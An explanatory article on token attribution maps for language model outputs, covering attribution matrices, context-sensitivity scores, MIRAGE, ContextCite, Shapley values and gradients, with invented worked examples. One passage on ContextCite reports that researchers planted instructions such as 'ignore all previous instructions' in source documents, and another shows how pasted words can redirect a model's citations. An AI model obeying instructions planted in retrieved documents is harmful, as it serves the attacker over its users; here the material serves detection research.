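# Token-level attribution maps of language model outputs: what highlighted tokens show about the use of sources, and where they mislead

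## What is a token attribution map?

A token attribution map colours pieces of text by how much they had to do with what a language model wrote. The coloured text may be the model's answer or the documents in its input. Each word's colour represents its attribution score, a number that measures how much one piece of input influenced one piece of output according to a stated method. Developers use these maps to work out why a model gave a strange answer, and people who build question-answering systems use them to show which passage a sentence came from.

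### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Bridge" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one (the most likely, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. So when the model reaches the sixth word of an answer, its input contains the user's prompt and the five words it has already written, which are called the generated prefix. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that every generated token is first an output and then an input, which complicates any attempt to explain "the output" as a single thing.

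Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a sentence. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) scores each input token by its contribution to this sum. Logarithms also turn equal ratios into equal differences, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 both count as a drop of about 2.3.

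In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds texts relevant to the user's question, and the system adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. These texts are the source documents, as distinct from the training documents that the model learned from earlier. The model may be able to state a fact it learned in training with or without a source document, which causes much of the difficulty in reading attribution maps.

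### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to get a score is ablation, which means removing or replacing a piece of the input and measuring how far the probability of the output falls. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence this way: tokens influence a piece of generated text if removing them would substantially affect it. Ablation is slow because every removal requires another run of the model. It also leaves gaps in the text of a kind the model may never have been trained on. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes one way around the second problem. The company trained its model, Steerling-8B, to handle a special "blank" that replaces each input token being tested.

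Two other signals, gradients and attention weights, come from inside the model and take less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output probability would change if the numbers that represent an input token changed slightly. Attention weights are the proportions in which one component of the network, an attention head, mixes in information from each earlier token. A model can have hundreds of heads, and their weights differ. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry plotted three heads of the small model Phi-3.5-mini as it answered a question about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances that appear in the answer. The other two put high weights on words with no visible connection to the answer. Anyone who colours a document by raw attention therefore has to choose which heads to use.

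### The attribution matrix

Together, the scores form a table called the attribution matrix, with one row for each output token and one column for each input token. Each cell holds a score for how much the column's token influenced the row's token. *Week 7*, a course page from the interpretability research group Bau Lab, gives a toy example of a single row. The input is "The cat sat on the mat", the output token is "because", and the scores for the six input words, in order, are 0.02, 0.35, 0.15, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.12. The second "the" has the highest score, followed by "cat".

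The later rows are longer, since each new token has more text before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, formalize this as a table with two blocks. The left block is full and has a column for every prompt token. The right block has a column for every generated token, and only the cells below its diagonal hold scores, because a token can't influence one that came before it. Walker and Ewetz then set negative scores to zero and scale each row to add up to 1. Other methods keep the negative scores, which mark input that made the output less likely.

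*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) includes a small matrix of attribution scores. (Inseq is a software library for computing such scores, and the table is turned on its side, with outputs across the top.) The prompt is "To innovate one should" and the model continues "think outside the box". For "think", the score on "innovate" is 0.7, and the model gave "think" a probability of only 0.5. By "box", enough of the idiom is in place to make the next word nearly certain. Its probability is 0.99, most of the weight has moved to "think outside the", and the score on "innovate" has dropped to 0.15.

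In an invented example, a user asks, "When did the Halden bridge open, and what is it made of?" The system retrieves two documents. Document A reads, "The Halden bridge opened in 1931." Document B reads, "The Halden bridge is made of steel." The model answers, "The bridge opened in 1931 and is made of steel."

If we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation, the full matrix has ten rows and 34 columns, of which 25 are for the question and the two documents and nine are for the answer words before the last one. The table below shows five of the rows. It merges the question into one column and the generated prefix into another, and it omits the document words that score zero in these rows. The scores, like the bridge, are invented.

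| Answer token | Question | A: "opened" | A: "1931" | B: "made" | B: "steel" | Generated prefix | Both documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.40** |
| 1931 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | **0.75** |
| and | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | **0.10** |
| made | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| steel | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | **0.75** |

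The last column is no part of the matrix. It adds up the four document columns.

### Colouring the answer and colouring the documents

Nobody wants to read 34 columns, so tools turn the matrix into coloured text, and they do it in two common ways.

One way to show attribution is to colour the answer. Each answer token gets a single number for how much it depends on the documents, and higher numbers get darker shades. With the totals in the last column, "1931" and "steel" are dark, "opened" and "made" are paler, and "and" is almost blank. Many tools remove the source documents and measure how much the model's prediction of each answer token changes, instead of adding up a row. The result is a context-sensitivity score.

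The other way is to colour the documents. The user picks one answer token, and the tool shades the document words by the scores in that token's row. If the user picks "1931", the tool shades "1931" strongly and "opened" faintly in document A, and leaves document B unshaded. If the user picks "steel", the shading appears in document B instead. To explain a phrase such as "made of steel", tools usually add together the rows for its tokens.

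The two displays work well in sequence. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) combines them into one procedure for translation software. In its example, the software translates into French an English question asking whether "they" are at the hotel. It writes the masculine "ils" when it translates the question alone, but the feminine "elles" when the input includes the preceding sentences. The first step picks out "elles" as a token that depends on context, and the second looks for the earlier words that made it feminine. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the procedure to source documents under the name MIRAGE. In one example, MIRAGE traces the answer token "smaller" to the word "few" in the first document. It converts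 such pairs into ordinary numbered citations.

Some tools offer only the second display. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (2023) describes one that shows the document and the output as separate strips of text, where clicking a token selects its row of the matrix. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024), by Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, presents a Google tool that shades everything before the selected text, including the model's own earlier words. The tool can also add up token scores by word, sentence or paragraph, which helps with prompts of thousands of tokens.

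One case study illustrates what a map is good for. A developer's restaurant assistant tells a diner who can't eat eggs that the quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". When the developer selects that recommendation, the map gives the darkest shading to a line in one of the prompt's worked examples. That line correctly notes that onion soup contains onions, which the diner in the example dislikes. The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copy-and-paste slip. The map leads the developer close to the mistake, but the developer has to read the text to find it.

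### Influence, support and similarity

Highlighting looks much the same whether a tool measures influence, support or textual similarity. Document A influenced the token "1931" if the model would have been more or less likely to write it had document A been different or absent. Document A supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 if it says so, whether or not the model used it. Textual similarity means only that the document and the output share wording.

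In the bridge example, all of these point to the same documents, but in other cases they can point to different ones. If the model had learned the date in training and would have written "1931" with no documents at all, Document A would still support the answer but might have almost no influence on it. Sarti and colleagues found a similar case when they demonstrated Inseq on a question about the Hawaiian islands. The retrieved Wikipedia passages had little visible effect on the part of the response that answered the question, and the model still answered correctly when the researchers asked again without the passages.

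A source can also influence a statement without supporting it. Suppose document A had given the year as 1913 and the model had garbled it into 1931. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, uses a misread fact like this to separate "contributive" attribution, which looks for what caused a statement, from "corroborative" attribution, which looks for what supports it. A search for support might find nothing, but a search for causes would lead to the misread sentence, which someone correcting the answer needs to see.

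Support depends on the source and the statement, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists several tests for support: the source contains the same words, a valid paraphrase of them, or something from which the statement logically follows. Influence is specific to one model and one input, so comparing texts cannot establish it. Qi and colleagues note that some citation tools match answers to documents by similarity or by entailment (whether one text logically follows from another), and that neither kind of match implies that the document affected the answer.

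Similarity is the weakest of these relations, though it is easy to compute and looks convincing on a screen. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises its night-life. A model that could answer without the documents might cite the second merely because it contains the word "Berlin". They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

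Some highlighting tools show similarity, and their developers say so openly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system from the research institute Ai2 that highlights text in a model's response that also appears in its training documents. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that "we won't say this is the cause", although she thought a connection made intuitive sense.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a few shared words can change which source a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again with the Ledger passage still available. The model gave the same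 answer but cited the television episode instead. The same kind of edit moved about one citation in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web.

The plot summary does not support the answer. It resembles the answer only in wording, since both mention Batman and the Joker, and the four pasted words add to the overlap. Its influence differs by token. Pasting in the words changed the citation number but not the name "Heath Ledger", so the doctored summary influenced the citation number, and there is no sign that it influenced the name.

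## How is an output token found to depend on the documents?

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the edited document changed a citation number, which readers could see by comparing the two answers. Documents often have less visible effects. For example, they may raise a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing which word the model writes. Context-sensitivity scores can detect such effects because they compare the model's probabilities at each output token with and without the documents.

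### Running the model twice on one answer

The comparison starts with an answer that the model wrote with the documents in its input. The software keeps this answer fixed and runs the model over it twice, first with the question and the documents, then with the question alone. In each run, the software records the probabilities that the model assigns at each position, without generating new text. One run covers every position, so even a long answer needs only two runs.

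The answer has to be the same in the runs with and without the documents. Otherwise the model might write a different answer without them, and the tokens of the two answers could not be compared position by position. In the hotel example from Sarti and colleagues, removing the context changes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" to "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which moves the pronoun from second place to first. They therefore give the model "Sont-" in both runs and compare what it predicts next, a method they call force-decoding.

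Removing documents shortens the input and shifts the position of everything after them, and Bouke (2026) warns in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that this may cause part of the measured change. The run without documents also still contains the answer's earlier words, so a date that appears twice in the answer can score high the first time and close to zero the second.

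In the bridge example, suppose the model gives these probabilities (invented, like the bridge) to two words of its answer:

| Answer token | With documents | Without documents | Log ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1931 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 3.83 | 3.32 |

After "The bridge opened", anyone who knows English can reasonably guess the word "in", but not the year. Without document A, the model gives "1931" a probability of only 0.02.

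### The log ratio and the KL divergence

The simplest score is the token's log-probability with the documents minus its log-probability without them. It is called the log ratio because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "1931", the ratio is 0.92 / 0.02 = 46, and its natural logarithm is about 3.83. For "in", the ratio is about 1.02 and its logarithm is about 0.02.

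The log ratio uses only the token that the model wrote. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses every token that it could have written. If P(v) is the probability of a candidate token v with the documents and Q(v) its probability without them, then

KL = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In words, the software calculates the log ratio of every candidate, weights it by the candidate's probability with the documents, and adds up the results. To do this by hand for "1931", we can treat all the other tokens as one outcome, with a probability of 0.08 with the documents and 0.98 without:

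0.92 × ln(0.92 / 0.02) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 / 0.98) ≈ 3.52 − 0.20 = 3.32.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. A real calculation keeps the other tokens separate, which can raise the total but never lower it.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the log ratio and the KL divergence to detect machine-written text, explains how they relate. The log ratio is the gain in log-probability for the token that is actually there, and the KL divergence is the average gain to expect when the model picks the next token.

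The log ratio and the KL divergence can disagree. Suppose that after "The bridge" the model gives "opened" a probability of 0.5 with and without the documents, but the documents raise "is" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lower "was" from 0.4 to 0.1. The log ratio for "opened" is zero because its probability didn't change, while the KL divergence is about 0.42 because the probabilities of other tokens did. When the software draws an unlikely token, the log ratio can be large while the KL divergence is small. If the documents raise that token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its log ratio is 4.6, but the KL divergence is only about 0.04 when all other tokens are grouped together.

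Another difference is that only the log ratio can be negative. It is negative when the documents made the written token less likely, as when a model writes a date that the documents contradict. A high KL divergence means that the documents changed the prediction, perhaps in favour of a word other than the one written.

Many newer methods use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. It gives the same result whichever run comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. For "1931" it is about 0.50. Some of these methods make the comparison while the model is writing. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) pushes the model harder towards words from the source when the divergence is large. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) takes a small divergence as a sign that the documents don't matter at that step, and also checks the model's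 confidence before falling back on the prediction without them.

### Which score works best?

The best measure depends on what the score is for. Sarti and colleagues tested measures on 650 English–French translations in which annotators had marked words that depend on earlier sentences. The KL divergence found these words at least as well as measures based on the written token alone. The worst measure was the share of the gradient scores that fell on the context, a form of attribution mass. So adding up a row of the attribution matrix, as in the last column of the first bridge table, may be a poor substitute for running the model twice.

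These results probably understate how well the better measures work. The annotators had marked only certain pronouns and ambiguous words, so the evaluation counted other words as mistakes even when they did depend on context. For example, the measures flagged "votre", the formal "your", where the translation software was matching the politeness of the earlier sentences.

Bouke's task was to find sentences that the documents don't support, on the theory that removing the documents should barely affect the probability of such a sentence. Here the average log ratio did better. It ranked a random unsupported sentence as less supported than a random supported one 74.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two scores based on Jensen–Shannon divergence did so 65% and 61% of the time. One likely reason is that a document changes the model's predictions whether it supports a sentence or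 contradicts it, and the divergence has no sign to distinguish the two.

Bouke's scores came from models that had not written the answers. Scoring with a separate model is useful for checking a commercial system whose probabilities are hidden, but it measures how much the scoring model depends on the documents. The model that wrote the answer may have used them differently.

Whether a method scores single tokens or whole sentences may matter more than the formula it uses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether ten methods could distinguish facts that a model took from its documents and facts that it had learned in training. To find the true source of each fact, they replaced a value in the documents, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, that value must have come from training. The best method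 ranked the claims correctly about 79% of the time, averaged over six models, when it compared the two runs at the value itself. Similar comparisons averaged over the whole sentence reached 67% to 70%. Averaging dilutes the signal if only one of the perhaps dozen tokens in a sentence is in dispute.

Abbas and colleagues got that 79% with the advantage of already knowing which token to look at. When they scored every number in the answer, the result for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 76% to 67%. They also conclude that the score reflects what the model already knew, which may differ from what it used.

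The same experiment also shows why the run without documents is necessary. On five of the six models, the probability of the date with the documents present was no better than chance at separating remembered facts from facts the model had read. With the documents in the input, a model can give the date a high probability either because it remembers the date or because it has read it there.

### How MIRAGE turns scores into citations

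MIRAGE is the most complete system that applies this comparison to source documents. Sarti and colleagues' original procedure, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), was for translation, and they used it partly to look for odd behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. In one case, a translation model turned the match score "26-00" into "26:00", and PECoRe traced the change to a kick-off time, "10:00", in the preceding sentence.

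In the first step of MIRAGE, Qi and colleagues calculate the KL divergence at every answer token and select the tokens with high scores. By default, a token counts as context-sensitive if its score is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the answer. Here are invented scores for the whole bridge answer:

| The | bridge | opened | in | 1931 | and | is | made | of | steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
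| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2.10 |

The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation 1.09, so the cut-off is 1.71. "1931" and "steel" pass, and the other eight tokens don't.

The second step is to look for the document words that led the model to each selected token. For "1931", the software removes the documents, keeps the prefix "The bridge opened in", and checks which token the model would choose instead, say, "1928". It then restores the documents and calculates how much more probable "1931" is than "1928". Each document word's score is the size of the gradient of this difference with respect to that word.

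This is a contrastive gradient, which measures what favors "1931" over "1928". A gradient for "1931" alone would also attribute it to words that merely make a year likely, such as "opened". Those words make "1928" more likely too, so much of their effect should cancel out in the contrast. In Qi and colleagues' example, the contrast is between "smaller", which the model wrote, and "PC", which it would have written without the documents.

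The contrastive gradient's score is the size of a gradient, so it is always positive, and a word that made "1931" less likely could score as high as one that made it more likely. The contrast also vanishes if the model would choose "1931" with or without the documents. The documents might raise its probability from 0.4 to 0.95, enough to pass the first step, but the formula would then subtract the probability of "1931" from itself. Sarti and colleagues also tested a gradient of the KL divergence, which doesn't need an alternative token. Other methods trace influence to passages without using gradients.

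The software keeps only the highest-scoring document words, either the top three or the top 5%, and looks up which document each one belongs to. It joins word pieces back into whole words and merges neighbouring answer words into one span if they point to the same documents. Each sentence then cites every document that any of its selected tokens points to. The bridge sentence would cite document A because of "1931" and document B because of "steel".

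This method requires access to the model's internals, so it works only on models with downloadable weights. It takes two ordinary runs plus a gradient calculation for each selected token. The gradients take the most computation, but the first step rules out most of the answer's tokens, so few need them. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) instead marks each document with an identifier token and reads the scores the model gives those identifiers as it writes each word.

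### How well do the citations match human judgement?

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Each item has a question, retrieved documents and a one-sentence answer from a known model. Annotators had judged whether each document supports the answer.

The MIRAGE paper tests its method only on answers that the model would really give. The dataset doesn't record the order in which the model received the documents, so they were shuffled up to 200 times per question until the model produced the recorded answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples.

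The baseline was TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that predicts whether one text entails another. It was trained mostly on English, so Qi and colleagues ran it on both the original texts and machine translations into English. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method agreed with the annotators. Both MIRAGE rows show results using the top 5% of document words.

| Method | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
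|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 33.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| TRUE, translated into English | 82.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, default cut-off | 81.7 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated cut-off | 84.4 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

The calibrated version replaces the default cut-off with one fixed value, chosen to best match human labels on 142 other examples. Without those labels, MIRAGE still scores within a point of the translated baseline, and it doesn't need a second large model or a translation system. Keeping only the top three document words lowers the default version's average to 79.0%.

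Qi and colleagues also ran MIRAGE on the full dataset, forcing the model to produce answers it would not have given by itself. Agreement was 82.7% with the default cut-off and 86.9% with a calibrated one. Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on 250 labelled examples, did better, at 94.1%.

These percentages measure how often MIRAGE's estimates of influence agree with the annotators' judgments of support. If a model would have given the right answer without a document that states it, a perfect measure of influence would leave that document out, and the test would count the omission as a mistake. High agreement therefore means that influence and support usually coincide on these questions. It doesn't show how accurately MIRAGE measures influence, and Qi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

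The second test used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with five retrieved documents for each question. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Zephyr β and LLaMA 2 Chat wrote answers of several sentences with citations. Qi and colleagues deleted those citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. This test had no human labels, so they used TRUE to evaluate the citations. The score was F1, which combines precision (whether each citation is needed) and recall (whether the cited documents together support the sentence).

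With the top 5% setting, MIRAGE raised F1 from 30.6 to 45.6 on Zephyr's answers, and from 26.0 to 27.6 on LLaMA's. For LLaMA, recall rose from 19.8 to 29.1, but precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2. The models' own citations were also a weak baseline, because neither model had special training in citing sources and both left more than half of their sentences without a citation, which the scoring system counts as zero.

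One answer shows how easily influence can be confused with support. Asked about a library alarm, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. One document says that entering a code will stop the siren after someone sets it off by accident. TRUE and Zephyr's own citation both pointed to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues treat this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't mention prevention. But a document can influence an answer that misstates it, and the wording here is so close that some influence seems likely, in which case MIRAGE missed it.

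The reverse also happens. When a model wrote the name of a website, "Science ABC", MIRAGE pointed to two documents that contain the name. Both may well have made those two words more likely, but the software then cited them for the whole sentence, which they don't support.

### What the cut-off hides

MIRAGE's default cut-off depends on the other scores in the same answer, so it selects tokens whose scores are high relative to the rest of that answer, though not necessarily high in absolute terms.

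If we divide all ten scores for the bridge answer by 100, "1931" scores 0.033, roughly what we would get if the documents had raised its probability from 0.83 to 0.92. The documents hardly matter in this answer. But the mean and the standard deviation also shrink by a factor of 100, so the software still selects "1931" and "steel". If we instead add 3 to each of the original scores, every word, even "The", depends heavily on the documents. The mean rises by 3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the software again selects only "1931" and "steel". A map that colours only the selected tokens looks identical for all three answers.

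The rule can also select no tokens when the documents shaped nearly the whole answer. If nine of ten tokens score 3 and the last scores 0, the mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the cut-off is 3.6 and no token passes. Unless all the scores are equal, the rule can never select more than half of the tokens. For this reason alone, the coloured fraction of an answer is not a reliable measure of the fraction that came from the documents.

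Within a single answer, the rule is more sensible than these examples suggest, because most tokens don't need distant text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far back a model has to read to predict the next word of an ordinary document. For documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. The study counted only words that the model predicted correctly and confidently, so the figure for all words may be lower. Still, it suggests that a typical answer has many scores near zero and a few peaks, which a relative cut-off is good at finding. The rule causes problems when someone compares the maps of two answers.

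The relative rule is still in use. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) runs PECoRe with the same cut-off of one standard deviation to decide which passages to give a small language model. Sarti and colleagues moved to two standard deviations when they searched unlabelled translations, which selects fewer tokens but is still a relative cut-off.

A fixed cut-off can separate weak effects from strong ones, but someone has to choose it. MIRAGE's calibrated version and Bouke's detector both use human labels to do so. Those labels record support, so the cut-off is set where influence best predicts support. Bouke also had to reset it for each new dataset.

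*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) measures how the documents change the model's uncertainty about the next token. The change is positive if the documents make the model more certain and negative if they make it less certain, so zero is a natural cut-off. The method treats a token with a negative change as a possible conflict between the documents and what the model learned in training. Zero is useless as a cut-off for the KL divergence, because almost any change to the input raises that score slightly above zero.

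Even with a fixed cut-off, the results depend heavily on the value chosen. Vakilian and colleagues tried two limits on how far a prediction from recent text could differ from the prediction with the full text. Recent text was usually enough under the looser limit, but many more predictions needed nearly the whole document under the stricter one. Showing the raw scores on the same colour scale for every answer would at least let readers tell the first bridge answer from the one whose scores are a hundred times smaller.

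## How is the influence traced to particular passages?

A high context-sensitivity score for "1931" shows that the documents mattered to that word, but not which document or sentence did. MIRAGE uses a contrastive gradient to find the passage. Other methods delete passages and check how the output changes, divide the credit among passages with a formula from game theory, use the model's attention weights, or look for words in the documents that resemble the answer. These methods require anywhere from almost no extra computation to thousands of extra runs of the model, and only some test what happens when a passage is missing.

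### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The software divides the documents into passages (sentences, paragraphs or even single words) and keeps the answer fixed. It then deletes one passage, runs the model over the same answer again, and records how far the log-probability falls:

score of passage i = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except i).

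The software explains a single word using that word's probability given the answer's earlier words. In the bridge example, suppose deleting document A lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.92 to 0.02, while deleting document B leaves it at 0.92. Document A then scores 3.83 and document B scores zero.

Leave-one-out takes one run per passage, plus one with all the passages included. That is practical for five documents but not for five thousand words. It also tests each passage only with all the others present, so if two documents both give the date, deleting either one may change nothing and both may score zero.

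ARC-JSD, a 2025 method, also removes one sentence at a time. For each answer token, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the sentence, then adds up the results. It takes as much compute as leave-one-out and has the same problem with duplicates. Unlike a leave-one-out score, a divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the answer more or less likely.

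### Removing many passages at once

ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many passages in each one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as the passages. Before each run, the software in effect flips a coin for every sentence to decide whether to delete it, so about half of them go. It then records the probability p of the original answer. After 32 runs, it has 32 random selections of sentences and 32 probabilities, and it fits a linear model to them:

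ln( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer. ContextCite predicts log-odds, which can take any value, because a linear model of the probability could predict values below 0 or above 1.

The log-odds of "1931" are 2.44 (p = 0.92) when document A is present and −3.89 (p = 0.02) when it is absent, with or without document B. If we treat each bridge document as one passage, an exact fit gives document A a weight of 6.33 and document B a weight of zero.

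Determining a weight for every sentence normally takes at least as many runs as there are sentences. ContextCite needs fewer because most sentences don't matter to any given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and they usually found only a handful of relevant sentences, even in long documents. ContextCite therefore fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to find the two that mattered. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, as the linear model assumes.

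With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose deletion made the answer less likely. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in documents, such as "ignore all previous instructions". When the model followed one, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

LASSO can also set a weak but real influence to zero. More runs help, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues got better scores with up to 256. They also tried ContextCite on single words, and the same procedure works, although some critics describe it as limited to sentences. The obstacle to using single words is mainly the extra computation. A more basic limitation is that each passage gets a single weight, regardless of what the other passages contain.

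### Shapley values

Suppose document A says only that the Halden bridge opened in the same year as the town hall, and a new document C says that the town hall opened in 1931. Both documents are now needed to date the bridge, so the probability of "1931" is 0.92 with both and 0.02 with one or neither. To keep the numbers simple, we can measure the fall in probability instead of log-probability. Leave-one-out then gives each document a score of 0.90. The scores add up to 1.80, twice the amount by which the two documents together raised the probability.

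The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, avoids this double counting. It averages what a passage adds over all the groups of other passages that it could join. If there are N passages and v(S) is the probability of the answer when only the group S is present, then

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σₖ average of ( v(S plus i) − v(S) ),

where k runs from 0 to N − 1, and for each k the average covers every group S of k other passages. In the town hall example, document A adds nothing by itself and 0.90 when document C is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Document C's is the same, and the two add up to 0.90.

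If both documents stated the date, either one would be enough, and each would again get 0.45. So the Shapley value doesn't distinguish two necessary documents from two interchangeable ones. ContextCite's linear model has the same problem. Without the LASSO penalty, it would give each document half of the total change in log-odds in both cases.

The number of runs is a bigger obstacle. N passages form 2ᴺ groups, so an exact calculation for 98 sentences would take about 3 × 10²⁹ runs. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating Shapley values for a much simpler predictor than the language model. For each document token, the software stores an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) of the words before it in its sentence. To explain an answer token, it embeds the question and the answer so far, then finds the document positions where the preceding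 words are most similar. The tokens at those positions "vote" on what comes next. The value v(S) is 1 if the vote produces the actual answer token and 0 otherwise.

Computing exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour predictor like this takes a number of steps proportional to at most N², or to N if only the single nearest neighbour votes, as in Xiao and colleagues' setting. It requires no ablation runs of the language model.

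But the credit then describes the nearest-neighbour predictor. A document token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. In the town hall example, the "1931" in document C could get positive credit but no token in document A could, even though the model needed both documents.

Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on two datasets that mark certain words in an answer and record which passage they came from. People wrote the answers in QuoteSum by joining quotations from several passages. The answers in Verifiability-Granular came from commercial AI search engines. They compared TokenShapley mainly with a method based on the model's hidden states, from *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose the right passage.

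| Method | QuoteSum: Llama 3 | Mistral | Yi | Verifiability-Granular: Llama 3 | Mistral | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Hidden states, as rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 83.9 | 80.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Hidden states, as originally published | – | 90.0 | 89.2 | – | 77.7 | 77.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 11 to 23 points is the gap between TokenShapley and the rerun on Verifiability-Granular. The gain over the originally published figures is about 7 points on that dataset and 2 on QuoteSum. Verifiability-Granular has only 197 test examples, so 7 points is about 14 examples.

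More importantly, none of the tested models wrote the answers in these datasets, so a high score shows that a method is good at finding where words appear. Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring influence. They deleted the sentences each method selected from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of the model's own summary fell. Deleting TokenShapley's selections lowered it by 1.01 for Llama 3 and 1.33 for Mistral. ContextCite with 64 runs did better, at 1.38 and 1.48, but it is fitted directly to this kind of effect.

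### Gradients

Let x be the embedding of an input token and f(x) be the log-probability of an answer token. One backward pass, which works back through the model's calculation from output to input, gives the gradient ∂f/∂x for every input token.

The gradient norm scores each token by the overall size of its gradient, as MIRAGE does. Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

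score = x₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂f/∂x₂ + …

The result, which can be negative, estimates how much f would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros, assuming f changes linearly along the way.

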